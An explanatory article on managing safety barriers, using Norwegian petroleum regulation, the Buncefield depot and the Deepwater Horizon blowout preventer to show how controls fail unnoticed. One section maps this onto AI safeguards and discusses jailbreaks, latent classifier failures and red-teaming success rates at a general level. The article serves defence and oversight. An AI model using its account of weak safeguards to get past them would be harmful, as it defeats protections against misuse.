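# Barrier management: how safety-critical controls degrade over time, and what this means for AI safeguards

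## What is a safety barrier, and why can it fail unnoticed?

A safety barrier is a measure that detects a dangerous situation, stops it from developing or limits the harm. Barrier management means putting these measures in place and keeping them working for as long as a plant runs. Much of its vocabulary comes from the regulation of Norwegian oil and gas production, where one leak can kill many people. Developers of advanced AI models rely on comparable measures, called safeguards, to keep people from misusing a model and to limit what the model itself can do. In both fields, a measure can stop working while the rest of the system runs as usual.

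### A gas detector and the terms that describe it

When a gas detector on an offshore platform senses a leak, the control system automatically disconnects anything that could ignite the gas and shuts down production. Gas under pressure remains in the pipework, so an operator in the control room can then open valves that release it to the flare stack. This example comes from *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), a memorandum by the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (PSA, since renamed Havtil). The memorandum explains the thinking behind PSA's legal requirement for barriers, Section 5 of the Management Regulations, but has no legal force itself.

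A barrier function is the task that a barrier performs. Havtil's guideline to the same rule gives examples such as preventing leaks, preventing ignition and ensuring safe evacuation. A broad function usually divides into narrower ones. PSA splits "reduce explosion risk" in several steps into tasks as specific as detecting the leak, isolating the leaking segment and lowering the pressure in it.

Barrier elements are whatever performs the function, and the regulator recognises three kinds:

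- Technical elements are equipment and systems. On the platform these include the detector, the logic that processes its signal, the push buttons and the valves.
- Organisational elements are people with defined roles and specific competence, such as the control room operator.
- Operational elements are the actions those people must carry out, in this case starting the pressure relief.

PSA reduces the scheme to one question, "who does what with which equipment", because its audits had found that companies looked after the equipment and largely overlooked the people. Bunn, Dunford and Marshall report a similar imbalance in Britain in *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model* (2025), based on their inspections of offshore installations for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. Companies there generally had mature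 standards for technical elements but few or none for the actions people take.

Such a standard consists of performance requirements, which are verifiable statements of what an element must be able to do. In PSA's example from site security, guards must check an alarm and notify the police within two minutes. Requiring verification narrows what counts as a barrier element. A written procedure may help the operator relieve the pressure correctly, but PSA does not accept the procedure itself as an element. PSA observes that people in the industry tend to call anything helpful a barrier and then struggle to define verifiable requirements for it.

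PSA wants barrier elements to have three properties. Functionality is the effect an element has on the course of events, assuming it is present. Integrity is its ability to be in place and intact at all times. Robustness is its ability to cope with conditions somewhat different from those intended and to survive the accident itself. A detector that responds at the right gas concentration has functionality. If a technician disconnects it for maintenance and forgets to reconnect it, it loses its integrity. If the heat of a small fire disables it, it lacks robustness.

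Performance-influencing factors, such as maintenance, fatigue, competence and weather, affect how well a barrier element works. PSA gives the example of a rescue boat that the crew cannot launch in heavy weather. A barrier is impaired if it is missing, not working or below its performance requirement. A compensating measure is a temporary step that reduces the risk until someone repairs the barrier.

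### Barriers and safe design

Norwegian rules distinguish barriers from what PSA calls a "safe and robust solution", meaning a design and a way of operating that are meant to prevent dangerous situations. Keeping hot surfaces away from equipment that might leak diesel oil is one example. Barriers deal with the dangerous situations that arise anyway, which PSA expects from time to time however good the design.

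Whether something is part of the safe solution or a barrier depends on its role, so the same object can be both. A platform's steel structure is mainly part of the safe solution, since no work could take place without it. When a ship collides with the platform, the steel becomes a barrier element, because it has to stay standing long enough for people to leave. Standards Norway's *Annex K* (2026), which deals with marine systems, also distinguishes barriers by their role, which is to protect in a failure, hazard or accident by identifying the situation, reducing the possibility of escalation or limiting the consequences.

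Everyday operation uses much of the safe solution, so people have some chance of noticing a weakness there. They have less chance with barriers, which do their work outside normal operation. Some barriers are passive, like a firewall, and need no activation. Others are active, like the chain from gas detector to shutdown, and every link has to respond at the right moment. PSA prefers passive barriers to active ones, and automatic activation to activation by a person.

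### Failure on demand

A crew will soon know if a production pump stops, but a failed gas detector can go unnoticed because, when there is no leak, it gives the same reading as a working one. The trade magazine cpp's *Detect and assess exposures* describes how this can happen. A common type of transmitter reports gas as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, with 4 meaning no gas. An internal fault can leave the signal at 4 while the gas reaches a dangerous concentration, so the control room display shows no gas. HSE's *Leak / gas detection*, which lists points that operators should cover in their safety reports, describes the same fault as a detector failing in an "undetected unsafe state (reading zero)".

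Engineers call this a latent failure because it stays hidden until someone tests the barrier or an accident requires it to work. A barrier that does not respond when needed has failed on demand. The usual remedy is a proof test, a periodic check meant to reveal latent failures. The interval between tests is one of the inputs engineers use to estimate how much of the time a barrier is likely to be out of action. Without a test that can reveal it, a latent failure can persist for years on a plant that runs well.

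The Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, had a safety barrier that passed its tests but did not work. On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank at the depot, Tank 912, overflowed. The tank had a gauge that showed the level in the control room and sounded alarms, and above that an independent switch that should have closed the incoming pipelines automatically. The gauge froze at 03:05, and the switch never reacted. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and soon after 06:00 the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that burned for five days.

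The 2011 report *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority (the two British bodies that jointly regulate major-hazard sites), explains that the switch had a lever for testing. Raising the lever imitated a full tank and set off the alarm. The tester then had to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there, because the switch could no longer respond to rising fuel if the lever dropped any lower. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and installed the switch without it. The alarm could therefore sound correctly during a test, and the lever could then drop and disable the switch.

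HSE warned other depots about the design in 2006. The amended version, *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), describes switches that appear normal when tested but do not work in service. Where operators could not confirm that their switches worked, HSE suggested close supervision and measuring the fuel level by dipping, which are compensating measures as defined above.

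Nobody established when the switch on Tank 912 stopped working. The contractor had fitted it on 1 July 2004, so it can have been out of action for at most about 17 months. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch was also not working, and they kept the tank in use until the replacement came. A neighbouring tank, one of the busiest, had been filled and emptied as usual for at least nine months without any such switch.

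Two layers of protection helped less at Buncefield than one might expect. Havtil requires important barriers to be independent, so that a single fault cannot disable several of them. The gauge and the switch appeared independent because they broke down for different technical reasons, but the same contractor looked after both. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. The COMAH Competent Authority points out that this unreliability made the site more dependent on the switch, while the disabled switch made it more dependent on the gauge. Safety engineers often picture layered barriers as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. Bunn, Dunford and Marshall add that the holes open, close, move and change size.

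For these reasons, the original approval of a design is weak evidence of a barrier's present condition. Approval can establish that the barrier would work as designed if its designers' assumptions held. PSA lists staffing, operating conditions, responsibilities and the equipment itself among the things that change afterwards. Competence also fades without practice. When an assumption stops being true, the conclusions that relied on it are no longer supported, even if nobody has altered the barrier. At Buncefield, throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and audits checked whether safety systems existed but not whether they worked.

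Good design and rigorous design review can remove some of the ways a barrier can fail unnoticed. The switch's lower lever position served no purpose on Tank 912, and the investigators thought a rigorous review of the design changes could have removed the fault early on. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that made the position impossible. Checks during operation are still needed to find the faults that design doesn't remove.

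### AI safeguards in the same terms

PSA applies its scheme to intruders as well as accidents, with fences, cameras and guards as the barrier elements, and considers the principles equally relevant to cyber security. That makes the step to AI a fairly short one, since many AI safeguards also exist to stop people who mean harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, describe developers arranging several kinds in layers, so that one may hold where another gives way. The main types are these:

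- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers often attack the model during training and teach it to resist what they find.
- Classifiers are separate models that screen what users send and what the main model answers, and that block or flag harmful material.
- Account monitoring means that the developer logs how customers use the model, looks for signs of misuse and intervenes.
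- Access limits restrict who may use a model or its most dangerous capabilities.
- Containment restricts what an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, can reach. Cutting off the network during a test is one example.

AI safeguards that act as barriers are seldom purely technical. A classifier may flag a conversation, but an employee has to read the flag and decide whether to suspend the account, so the safeguard also has organisational and operational elements. Some other measures are closer to safe design. For example, a developer may remove dangerous material from the training data in the hope that the model never acquires the knowledge, which would leave nothing to block. Refusal training is somewhere in between, because it is part of the model but matters only when a harmful request arrives.

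Unlike a gas leak, the demand on these safeguards often comes from someone trying to get past them. A jailbreak is an input or method that makes a model give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. A classifier on a busy service handles traffic all day, so operators would probably notice if it broke down completely, but they may not notice a latent failure that only one unusual phrasing exposes. Unless another layer catches the exchange, it looks like ordinary use.

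Red teaming, in which a developer commissions people to try to defeat its safeguards, is the closest equivalent to a proof test. It can reveal only the weaknesses that testers think to look for. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports progress in combining safety-trained models with filters and monitors, but also that the rate of successful attacks remains high. In tests with widely accessible jailbreaks, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that some systems resisted every family of attack it tried, while others had many vulnerabilities.

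AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The format comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering, and Bengio and colleagues note that its suitability for general-purpose AI is still in dispute. Documents of this kind can be unreliable. Buncefield's operator asserted compliance with industry codes in its safety report, but a contractor wrote the report, the board never scrutinised it, and the COMAH Competent Authority found parts of it "aspirational".

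A safety case depends more on safeguards as the model becomes more capable. If a developer can show that its model is unable to give meaningful help with, say, a biological weapon, a broken classifier does little harm. Once the developer can no longer show this, the safety case has to rest largely on the safeguards, which must work every day the model is available. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that tests before release could not rule out such misuse of their new models, and each added stronger protections as a precaution. Those tests did not demonstrate that the models had the capability, but by August 2026 *AI Security Leaderboard* described models as already highly capable in both offensive cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

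## What does Norwegian law require when a barrier weakens?

Companies that run Norwegian oil and gas facilities must know at all times which of their barriers are impaired, and must repair them or compensate for the impairment. These duties come from Section 5 of the Management Regulations, which apply offshore and to certain plants on land. *§ 5 Barriers*, from the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil, formerly PSA), gives guidance and the current text, last changed on 1 January 2015.

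### The duties in Section 5

Operators must establish barriers that "at all times" can identify conditions that may lead to an accident, make it less likely that one occurs and develops, and limit the harm. The same section of the law also deals with missing or impaired barriers. This suggests that a barrier may sometimes be out of order, although "at all times" read literally would forbid it, as long as the protection continues, if necessary through a temporary substitute.

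Where more than one barrier is needed, they must be sufficiently independent of each other. Sharing a contractor, as happened at Buncefield, can undermine this independence.

The operator must also set strategies and principles for designing, using and maintaining barriers, so that they keep their function for the facility's whole life. A barrier strategy starts from the hazards in a particular area and sets out which barrier functions the area needs, which elements perform them and where to find the performance requirements. PSA also wants the strategy to record the important assumptions behind each barrier. It does not require a separate document, as long as the information is easy to find.

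Personnel must know which barriers exist, what each one is for and which performance requirements apply to its elements. They must also know which barriers and elements are impaired. Record keeping alone cannot meet this duty, because nobody can record a latent failure that no test has revealed. PSA concluded in 2013 that companies therefore need systems for verifying that their barriers have the intended properties.

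Finally, operators must take the measures necessary to remedy or compensate for missing or impaired barriers. Section 5 leaves the operator to decide, under the regulator's supervision, how soon to make repairs, which compensating measures are acceptable and when production must stop. This lets one rule fit very different facilities, but its effectiveness depends heavily on the quality of the operator's assessment and on whether anyone checks it.

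### The memoranda and their legal force

The general requirement for barriers dates from the 2001 regulations, which took effect in 2002. Putting it into practice took much longer, and PSA did not issue its first memorandum on barrier management until December 2011. It revised the memorandum in January 2013 and March 2017.

According to the 2013 version, guidance was necessary because PSA's audits, investigations and surveys had found substantial differences in how companies understood the requirements, and therefore in how well they complied. The 2017 version addressed the neglect of people's tasks, separated barriers from safe design, and added chapters on the design and operating phases. PSA said the fundamental meaning had not changed.

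The memoranda are not part of the regulations, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from one. PSA wrote in 2017 that it was introducing no new requirements and would base its audits on the regulations. Ignoring the memoranda would still be unwise, because they show how the auditing body interprets Section 5. Binding rules also support some of the advice, such as the advice on staffing changes.

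### Barrier management during operation

The 2017 memorandum divides the work on an operating facility into five activities:

1. Operating the facility in line with its assumptions, requirements and technical condition. If the designers assumed supply vessels up to a certain size, for example, the operator should not receive larger ones.
2. Maintaining the necessary barrier performance. Equipment needs testing, inspection and maintenance, while people need training and drills.
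3. Measuring and verifying that performance. Drills can serve as tests, and so can real incidents and alarms if the operator records and evaluates them.
4. Keeping control of whatever contributes to risk and of the performance-influencing factors. Some of these change within hours, like the weather, and others over years, like the condition of materials.
5. Following up and improving the barrier management system itself, so that somebody assesses the results of all this testing and acts on them.

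A non-conformity is a departure from a requirement, and PSA extends the term to departures from the assumptions behind a barrier. Several small non-conformities can be critical in combination, so PSA wants companies to assess together those that affect barriers. Suppose in one area of a platform a water valve opens a few seconds late, a fire door does not seal properly and the emergency team is one person short. A company might find good reasons to accept each problem when looking at it separately, but in a fire in that area all three would matter at once.

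Companies can easily miss such combinations because of how they divide their work. In an example from PSA, one group of specialists is responsible for a safety-critical valve, a second for its instruments and a third for the pipeline. Each group may know its own part well, but no one may understand the whole barrier.

PSA treats organisational changes like technical modifications. If a company moves responsibilities between its offshore and onshore staff, or sets crew levels under a new or renegotiated contract with a subcontractor, it should investigate how this affects the barriers. This follows from the definition of barrier elements. If a control room operator has to open the valves that relieve pressure, cutting that position can disable the barrier, just as removing a valve can.

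Section 14 of the same regulations legally requires a review of such changes. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Guidelines regarding the management regulations*, updated in December 2024, apply this duty to changes in how people work and divide their tasks. The regulator also explains that there must be enough staff to handle busy periods and emergencies and to cover for people who are ill.

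### An example: too little fire water

In a hypothetical example with illustrative figures, a platform's firefighting water pump has a performance requirement of 10,000 litres a minute. During a routine test, the pump starts immediately but delivers only 8,500.

The fire-water system is impaired, even though it still produces a lot of water. A test that checked only whether the pump started would have missed the problem. In its 2013 memorandum, PSA distinguishes between a fire pump that fails to start and one that fails to deliver enough water at the right time and for as long as necessary. The technician records the result as a non-conformity. The operator then informs the control room, the emergency team and anyone planning work that could start a fire.

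**Assessment.** The operator next has to work out how the missing 1,500 litres affect safety. According to PSA, companies normally base performance requirements on the most serious incident. The remaining flow might therefore be enough for a small fire but not for the largest one the platform must be able to withstand. The cause also matters, because wear inside the pump affects only that pump, whereas a partly blocked seawater intake could also weaken a backup pump that draws from it. The operator considers any other open non-conformities in the affected areas at the same time.

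PSA considers it crucial that a compensating measure reduces the risk in the area and for the barrier function affected. If a fire pump delivers too little water, a second pump with enough tested capacity would make up the shortfall. Without one, the operator could shut down the part of the process that might feed the largest fire, so that the available water is enough for any fire that could still occur. A ban on welding would remove one cause of fire but add no water, so it might not be enough. Asking the crew to be careful would reduce the risk very little. PSA expects operators to work out some compensating measures in advance.

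To repair a weakened barrier, the maintenance team replaces the worn part and tries to find out why it wore, because otherwise the fault may return. If the new part differs from the old one, the operator checks how the difference will affect this and other barriers before installing it. Engineers call this management of change.

The team repeats the flow test under the same conditions, because a completed work order can't confirm the flow. Once the pump delivers 10,000 litres a minute, the operator can close the non-conformity, lift the compensating measure and inform the same people as before.

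PSA wants companies to review their performance requirements during operation. The operator could instead lower the requirement to 8,500 litres if a new analysis showed that the platform needs less water than before, perhaps because part of the plant has closed. Without such an analysis, changing the figure would only hide the impairment.

### Have companies and the regulator followed the rules?

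PSA's findings on compliance were mixed. In 2013 it wrote that serious incidents in Norway and abroad had shown that operational and organisational conditions needed substantial improvement. In 2017, when the barrier requirement was 15 years old, it still found companies neglecting the human elements. In Norwegian test data, some facilities also fell short of industry standards for selected equipment year after year.

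Part of the difficulty may be that people's performance is harder to verify than a pump's. PSA says that attending a course is not always enough and that companies must also assess the competence a person has achieved. It recommends drills and table-top exercises for this. Company culture is also an important influence, but PSA does not accept it as a barrier element because it would be difficult to set a verifiable requirement for it.

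In January 2019, the Office of the Auditor General (2019), which reports to the Norwegian parliament, criticized the regulator, PSA. It had examined PSA's supervision, mainly from 2013 to 2017, and concluded that in the cases it investigated, PSA had only a limited impact on how companies followed up safety. Companies did not always correct breaches that PSA had pointed out, and PSA did not always check whether they had.

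The clearest example was Goliat, an offshore platform operated by the oil company Eni. PSA had repeatedly found problems with the control of ignition sources, meaning anything that could set fire to leaking gas. In January 2016, PSA consented to the start of operations on the condition that Eni had fixed these problems and completed other work. Eni claimed to have corrected the serious breaches, but it had not.

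The companies presented their progress at a meeting, but PSA did not ask for documentation that they had met the conditions. After the consent, a critical review by Equinor, Eni's partner in the project, became available and showed that much work remained, but PSA did not ask for it. PSA ordered Eni to stop production only in autumn 2017, about a year and a half after the platform entered service, following a report of concern about the electrical system.

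PSA knew about recurring gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog at Equinor's onshore plant at Mongstad, but its 2016 maintenance audit covered the management system without verifying the condition of the plant. A serious gas leak occurred later that year, and the investigation found that several regulatory breaches had contributed directly to it. The Office of the Auditor General acknowledged that Equinor had known more about the problems than it told PSA during the audit.

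PSA also rarely used its stronger powers. It suspended operations once in the period under investigation and never imposed coercive fines or penalties. It regarded formal orders as very effective, and the Office of the Auditor General thought this reasonable where companies take their responsibilities seriously. The Goliat case suggests that the approach works poorly when a company doesn't take them seriously.

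The Minister of Labour and Social Affairs objected that the cases were unusually demanding and did not represent PSA's work as a whole. The Office of the Auditor General replied that it had deliberately chosen facilities that particularly needed follow-up, and that PSA had supervised them more closely than usual. The cases show that serious breaches could persist through years of close supervision when the regulator relied on meetings and written statements, but four such cases cannot establish how common these failures were.

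In *Honestly speaking*, an interview in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's journal, PSA's director general, Anne Myhrvold, did not accept that PSA had been naive. She argued that companies own the risk and that the whole Norwegian model would collapse if the regulator could not rely on them. She regarded Goliat as a rare exception. She also said that PSA was now demanding better documentation of how companies corrected non-conformities and would verify this itself where necessary.

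Myhrvold said in PSA's *Report from the Auditor General call for stricter supervision* that work on most of the criticised points had begun after a government white paper in 2018. PSA's *Annual report 2019* describes the areas for improvement as a yardstick for many of that year's activities.

PSA was auditing another Equinor platform, Martin Linge A, when the criticism appeared. Offshore Energy's *Equinor failed to correct Martin linge irregularities, regulator said* reports that PSA again found irregularities it had noted before. The audit covered materials handling, work at height and the working environment, so it is not direct evidence about barriers, but it suggests that the failure to correct known breaches extended beyond the cases the Office of the Auditor General had selected.

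A later evaluation of PSA, commissioned by the ministry, was more favourable. Haugen, Bye and colleagues (2022) interviewed more than 50 people from the industry for *Evaluering av Petroleumstilsynet* and compared audit and investigation reports from before and after the white paper. They concluded that PSA had changed in line with expectations and that this had affected the industry. They did not judge whether the change was large enough, or whether stricter supervision was the right way to reduce the risk of major accidents.

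The Office of the Auditor General has since closed the case. It is one of 13 investigations listed as needing no further follow-up in Stortinget's *Innstilling fra kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen om Riksrevisjonens oppfølging av forvaltningsrevisjoner*, a parliamentary committee report from the 2022–2023 session. Closing a case does not necessarily mean the problem is solved, since the same list includes an investigation of the navy's frigates, where the Office still considered the remaining problems very serious.

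### Paperwork, and accidents in which nothing breaks

A company that has to know which barriers are impaired will normally keep a register of them, and maintaining the register may become an end in itself. PSA warned in 2017 that without committed managers, barrier management quickly turns into documentation of "how good we are", with a static display of indicators that only appears to demonstrate control.

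Events at Goliat support the objection. Eni had misclassified items in its management system, so it lacked a complete overview of the outstanding work, and its assurances to the regulator were wrong. But the lesson is mainly about unverified records. Without a register, a crew starting its shift could not reliably learn which barriers were impaired, and assessing several non-conformities together would be very hard. A register is more useful when its entries rest on measurements, like the flow test above, and when someone from outside the team checks a sample of them against the equipment.

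Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a different objection, that accidents can arise from interactions in which no component fails. Suppose that a platform's gas detection system cuts the electricity supply to remove ignition sources, and that the fire-water pump runs on the same supply. If a hot surface then ignites the gas, there is no water because the pump has no power, even though the detector and the shutdown system did what their designers specified and the pump is in working order. Separate tests of the three would have found nothing wrong, and the register would have shown no impaired barriers.

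The Norwegian approach deals with part of this problem. The independence requirement should lead designers to look for dependencies such as a shared electricity supply. PSA also asks companies to consider both dependencies between barrier functions and realistic combinations of hazards. In 2013, PSA accepted that barrier management is not a complete solution and advised companies to draw on other approaches as well, including resilience engineering, which studies how organisations cope with unexpected conditions.

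These measures help only if somebody thinks of the interaction in time. Once an engineer notices that the pump and the ignition sources share a power supply, the company can write a performance requirement for backup power and test it like any other. Until then, the company could meet all its own performance requirements and still have the accident.

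## Why was the Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer defective before the blowout?

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17. Transocean owned the rig and was drilling the well for BP. A blowout preventer on the seabed should have sealed the well, but both of its redundant control units had hidden wiring faults.

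The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), the fullest account of these faults, concludes that the wiring faults probably did not decide the outcome. They had left the emergency system dependent on luck, but a flat battery happened to cancel one of them. The preventer then failed because the drill pipe inside it had bent out of position.

### What a blowout preventer does

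Drillers fill a well with a heavy fluid called drilling mud, whose weight keeps oil and gas in the rock. If the pressure in the rock exceeds the mud's, oil and gas flow into the well, an event drillers call a kick. A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on the wellhead that can close the well before a kick becomes an uncontrolled flow, or blowout. The drill pipe passes through the middle of the stack and continues up to the rig inside a wider pipe, the riser.

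The manufacturer Cameron built the Deepwater Horizon's preventer, which had been in use since the rig entered service in 2001. It had four kinds of closing device:

- Annular preventers are rubber rings that squeeze shut around the drill pipe or close an empty hole.
- Pipe rams seal the space around the drill pipe but cannot close an empty hole.
- The blind shear ram has blades that cut the drill pipe and then seal the well. It is an emergency device.
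- The casing shear ram cuts thicker pipe but does not seal the well.

BP and Transocean both required two barriers during various stages of the work, and they accepted an open blowout preventer as one of them, assuming that either the crew or an emergency system would close it in time. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out that this made the barrier dependent on people, who had to notice a kick, recognise the need to act and press the right button before the flow became too strong for the preventer to stop.

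### The deadman system

An explosion can cut the connection between the rig and the preventer, so that the buttons no longer work. The deadman system closes the blind shear ram automatically in this situation. Once the crew had armed it, the system checked for three conditions:

1. Electrical power and communication from the rig had failed.
2. The preventer's two control pods had lost communication with each other.
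3. Hydraulic pressure from the rig had failed.

If all three occurred together, the system used batteries and pressurised fluid stored on the seabed to close the ram.

The blue and yellow pods worked independently. Each contained two computer modules, A and B, and any one of the four should have been able to complete the sequence by itself. Each module had its own 9-volt battery, and the two modules in a pod shared a 27-volt battery that supplied the current to open the pod's valves.

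These were solenoid valves, in which current through a coil creates a magnetic field that lifts a plunger and lets hydraulic fluid through. Each valve had two coils, one for each module, and either coil could open the valve alone.

### What happened on 20 April 2010

The crew was temporarily closing the well so that a production facility could use it later. BP planned to replace much of the heavy mud with seawater before installing the upper cement plug, so the cement at the bottom had to hold back the oil and gas. The crew checked this cement with a negative pressure test, which involves lowering the pressure in the well and watching for signs that fluid is leaking in.

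BP and Transocean staff misread the test results and declared the test successful at about 20:00. The National Commission, a presidential inquiry, found that pressure had repeatedly built up in the drill pipe, which should have warned them of a leak. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the Commission's chief counsel could not determine exactly why the cement had failed.

A computer simulation for the Board suggests that oil and gas began entering the well at about 20:51. At 21:31 the driller noticed an odd pressure difference, and soon afterwards mud and gas reached the rig. The crew closed an annular preventer at about 21:43, but it leaked, probably because the flow had eroded the rubber. At about 21:47 they closed at least one pipe ram, which sealed the well.

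Gas that was already above the preventer kept rising through the riser, and the first explosions followed at about 21:49. A few minutes later, a crew member pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have closed the blind shear ram and released the rig from the well. The button had no effect because the explosions and fire had already cut communication with the preventer. The remaining protection was the deadman system.

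Investigators later found wires in the blue pod that were missing, broken, disconnected or in the wrong place. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, these faults falsely indicated that the rig's power and communications had failed. The pod therefore started using its 27-volt battery to check for a loss of hydraulic pressure, and the battery ran down before the accident. Neither module in the pod could then open a valve. No test established when or how the wiring had become faulty.

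The pod's batteries were also old. Engineering Services' *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), a technical study for the Board, found that Transocean had probably last replaced them in November 2007. Cameron recommended replacement after one year of operation. But age alone is a poor explanation for the flat 27-volt battery, because the 9-volt batteries in the same pod should have worn out sooner and still had enough power when investigators tested them.

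In the yellow pod, the valve that should have closed the blind shear ram in an emergency had one of its two coils wired backwards. The valve opened when only one coil received current, but when both did, their magnetic fields cancelled out and it stayed shut. If all the batteries in this pod had been good, the deadman system would probably have failed there too.

Module B's 9-volt battery was in poor condition. When investigators tested the deadman sequence ashore with the yellow pod, the ram closed after a delay in the first test and without delay in the next two. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board infers that the battery died during the first test, so module B's coil stopped opposing module A's, which then opened the valve. The Board confirmed that this mechanism was possible by miswiring a similar valve, which stayed shut with both coils on and opened when one lost power.

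The tests ashore took place at about 21°C, while the sea around the preventer was near 2°C. The electronics warmed the inside of the pod, but it was probably still cold enough to weaken a failing battery. The Board therefore thinks that module B was already not working on 20 April, and that module A opened the valve.

Closing the pipe ram had left high pressure inside the drill pipe and much lower pressure around it in the riser. No pipe is perfectly straight. Where it curves, the wall is longer on the outside of the curve, so the internal pressure acts on a larger area there and tends to bend the pipe further. A large enough pressure difference can make the pipe buckle. Engineers call the combined effect of this pressure difference and the forces along the pipe "effective compression".

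The blind shear ram was designed to cut a centred pipe. The pipe was off-centre, so part of it lay beyond the ends of the blades. The ram squeezed that part instead of cutting it, and could not close fully. It also punctured the pipe, which gave the oil and gas a new way out. If the Board's reconstruction is right, the emergency system reopened a well that the crew had sealed minutes earlier.

### Why testing did not reveal the faults

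BP and Transocean tested the preventer regularly. American rules followed a recommendation by the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's standards body, to operate every component at least once a week. The industry took "component" to mean each closing device, such as the blind shear ram, but not each way of operating it.

The blind shear ram could close in two ways. A low-pressure function, at about 1,500 pounds per square inch, was enough when the preventer held no pipe. A high-pressure function, at about 4,000, provided the force to cut pipe, and the deadman system relied on it. The two functions used different valves and controls. The crew could comply with the rules by testing the low-pressure function every week, and these tests never used the miswired valve.

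Frequent use of the high-pressure function could wear out the ram, which was a reason for caution. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought that testing the function from each pod at suitable intervals could ensure its reliability.

A test could also have revealed the wiring error before the valve went back into the pod. Internal emails suggest that Transocean's staff had rebuilt the valve on the rig. Cameron's and Transocean's written procedures for testing rebuilt valves both required the tester to switch on the two coils together, and the faulty valve would have stayed shut during that test. The Board found no record that anyone had tested the valve, which suggests that the test was either omitted or done badly.

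Another valve in the yellow pod, which adjusted the closing pressure of the upper annular preventer, had the same wiring error. No one noticed the error, even though the crew used the valve in ordinary drilling. The rig's daily reports mention no problem with that pressure. Engineering Services suggests that operators may have made the valve work by pressing its button repeatedly instead of holding it down. After the accident, a Cameron representative testing the valve noted that it was sluggish.

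The deadman system did not have to be tested, and American rules did not even require rigs like the Deepwater Horizon to have one. A 2003 study for the Minerals Management Service, then the offshore regulator, had warned that there was no way to verify that a deadman system worked and that a fault would become apparent only when the system failed in an emergency. Engineering Services found no evidence that anyone had tested critical deadman components before the preventer was lowered to the Macondo well. Once it was there, the crew could not check the batteries.

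A test of the complete system might not have helped much. The ram closes if any one of the four modules works, so the test would succeed even if three had failed and the preventer had no backup left. The crew could not test the modules separately with the rig's own controls, because Cameron had not designed the controls to allow it.

Cameron's factory test did check each module separately. In one part, the tester cuts power and communications to the module and waits 30 seconds to confirm that nothing happens. The tester then removes the hydraulic pressure, and the deadman sequence should start within 15 seconds. In the other part, the tester removes the hydraulic pressure first. If the blue pod's wiring faults had existed during this test, the sequence would have started as soon as the tester cut power and communications. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that neither the blue pod's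 wiring nor the yellow pod's faulty valve could have passed the factory tests.

A test at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion occurred in 2005, could also miss a fault. Technicians checked a critical high-level alarm every six months by pushing its float up with a metal rod. This hid a defect in the float, much as the test lever at Buncefield hid the condition of the switch. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid instead, which would have tested whether the float rose.

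As a remedy other than better testing, the Board suggested colour-coded plugs for the valves or, preferably, a design that nobody could assemble incorrectly.

### The 6⅝-inch drill pipe

For most of the drilling at Macondo, the crew used 6⅝-inch drill pipe, which the blind shear ram could not reliably cut. The preventer's manual listed this size as within the ram's capacity when the rig entered service in 2001. In 2007, Cameron published a new method for calculating that capacity, and by this method the pipe was too strong for the same ram.

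Transocean's well control manual required the ram to cut the heaviest drill pipe on the rig and seal the well "in one operation". Emails show that at least one senior supervisor responsible for the subsea equipment knew that the ram was not rated for the larger pipe.

The company's workaround was to cut the pipe with the casing shear ram and then close the empty hole with the blind shear ram. The driller could do this by hand, or the crew could set the emergency disconnect system to do it. The deadman system could not do it, because the preventer stored only enough hydraulic power for that system to close one ram. The autoshear, another automatic system, closes the blind shear ram if the upper part of the preventer accidentally separates from the lower part, but it could not use the casing shear ram.

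The workaround therefore compensated only while the crew could still control the preventer, and it offered no protection if an explosion cut the rig off from it. A management of change review could have found this gap by identifying which other systems depended on the blind shear ram. BP's rules required a documented risk assessment for any limit on the ram's cutting capacity, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found none from either company.

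The ram cut the larger pipe in June 2003, when the rig carried out an emergency disconnect, which is some evidence that it was able to. As the Board notes, one success does not show that the ram would work reliably, especially since a well's pressure affects the force it needs.

On 20 April, the pipe in the preventer measured only 5½ inches, a size Cameron had rated the ram to cut, so the larger pipe did not cause the failure. But under the likely conditions at Macondo, the ram could not have cut even a perfectly centred 5½-inch pipe if the annular preventer above it had sealed as intended. The trapped pressure would have been too great for the ram's hydraulic system.

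### Overdue maintenance and an inhibited alarm

Industry practice was to take a preventer apart and inspect it every three to five years. Investigators for the National Commission found that Transocean had not recertified major parts of the Deepwater Horizon's preventer since 2000. The company preferred to maintain equipment according to its condition. That method requires being able to check the condition, and nobody could check the deadman batteries on the seabed.

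In the weeks before the accident, an outside firm inspected the rig for Transocean. Its recommendations included recertifying the annular preventers, treating corrosion and replacing missing valve handles. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that this was a single inspection of the rig's general condition and did not systematically verify that the safety-critical equipment met its performance requirements.

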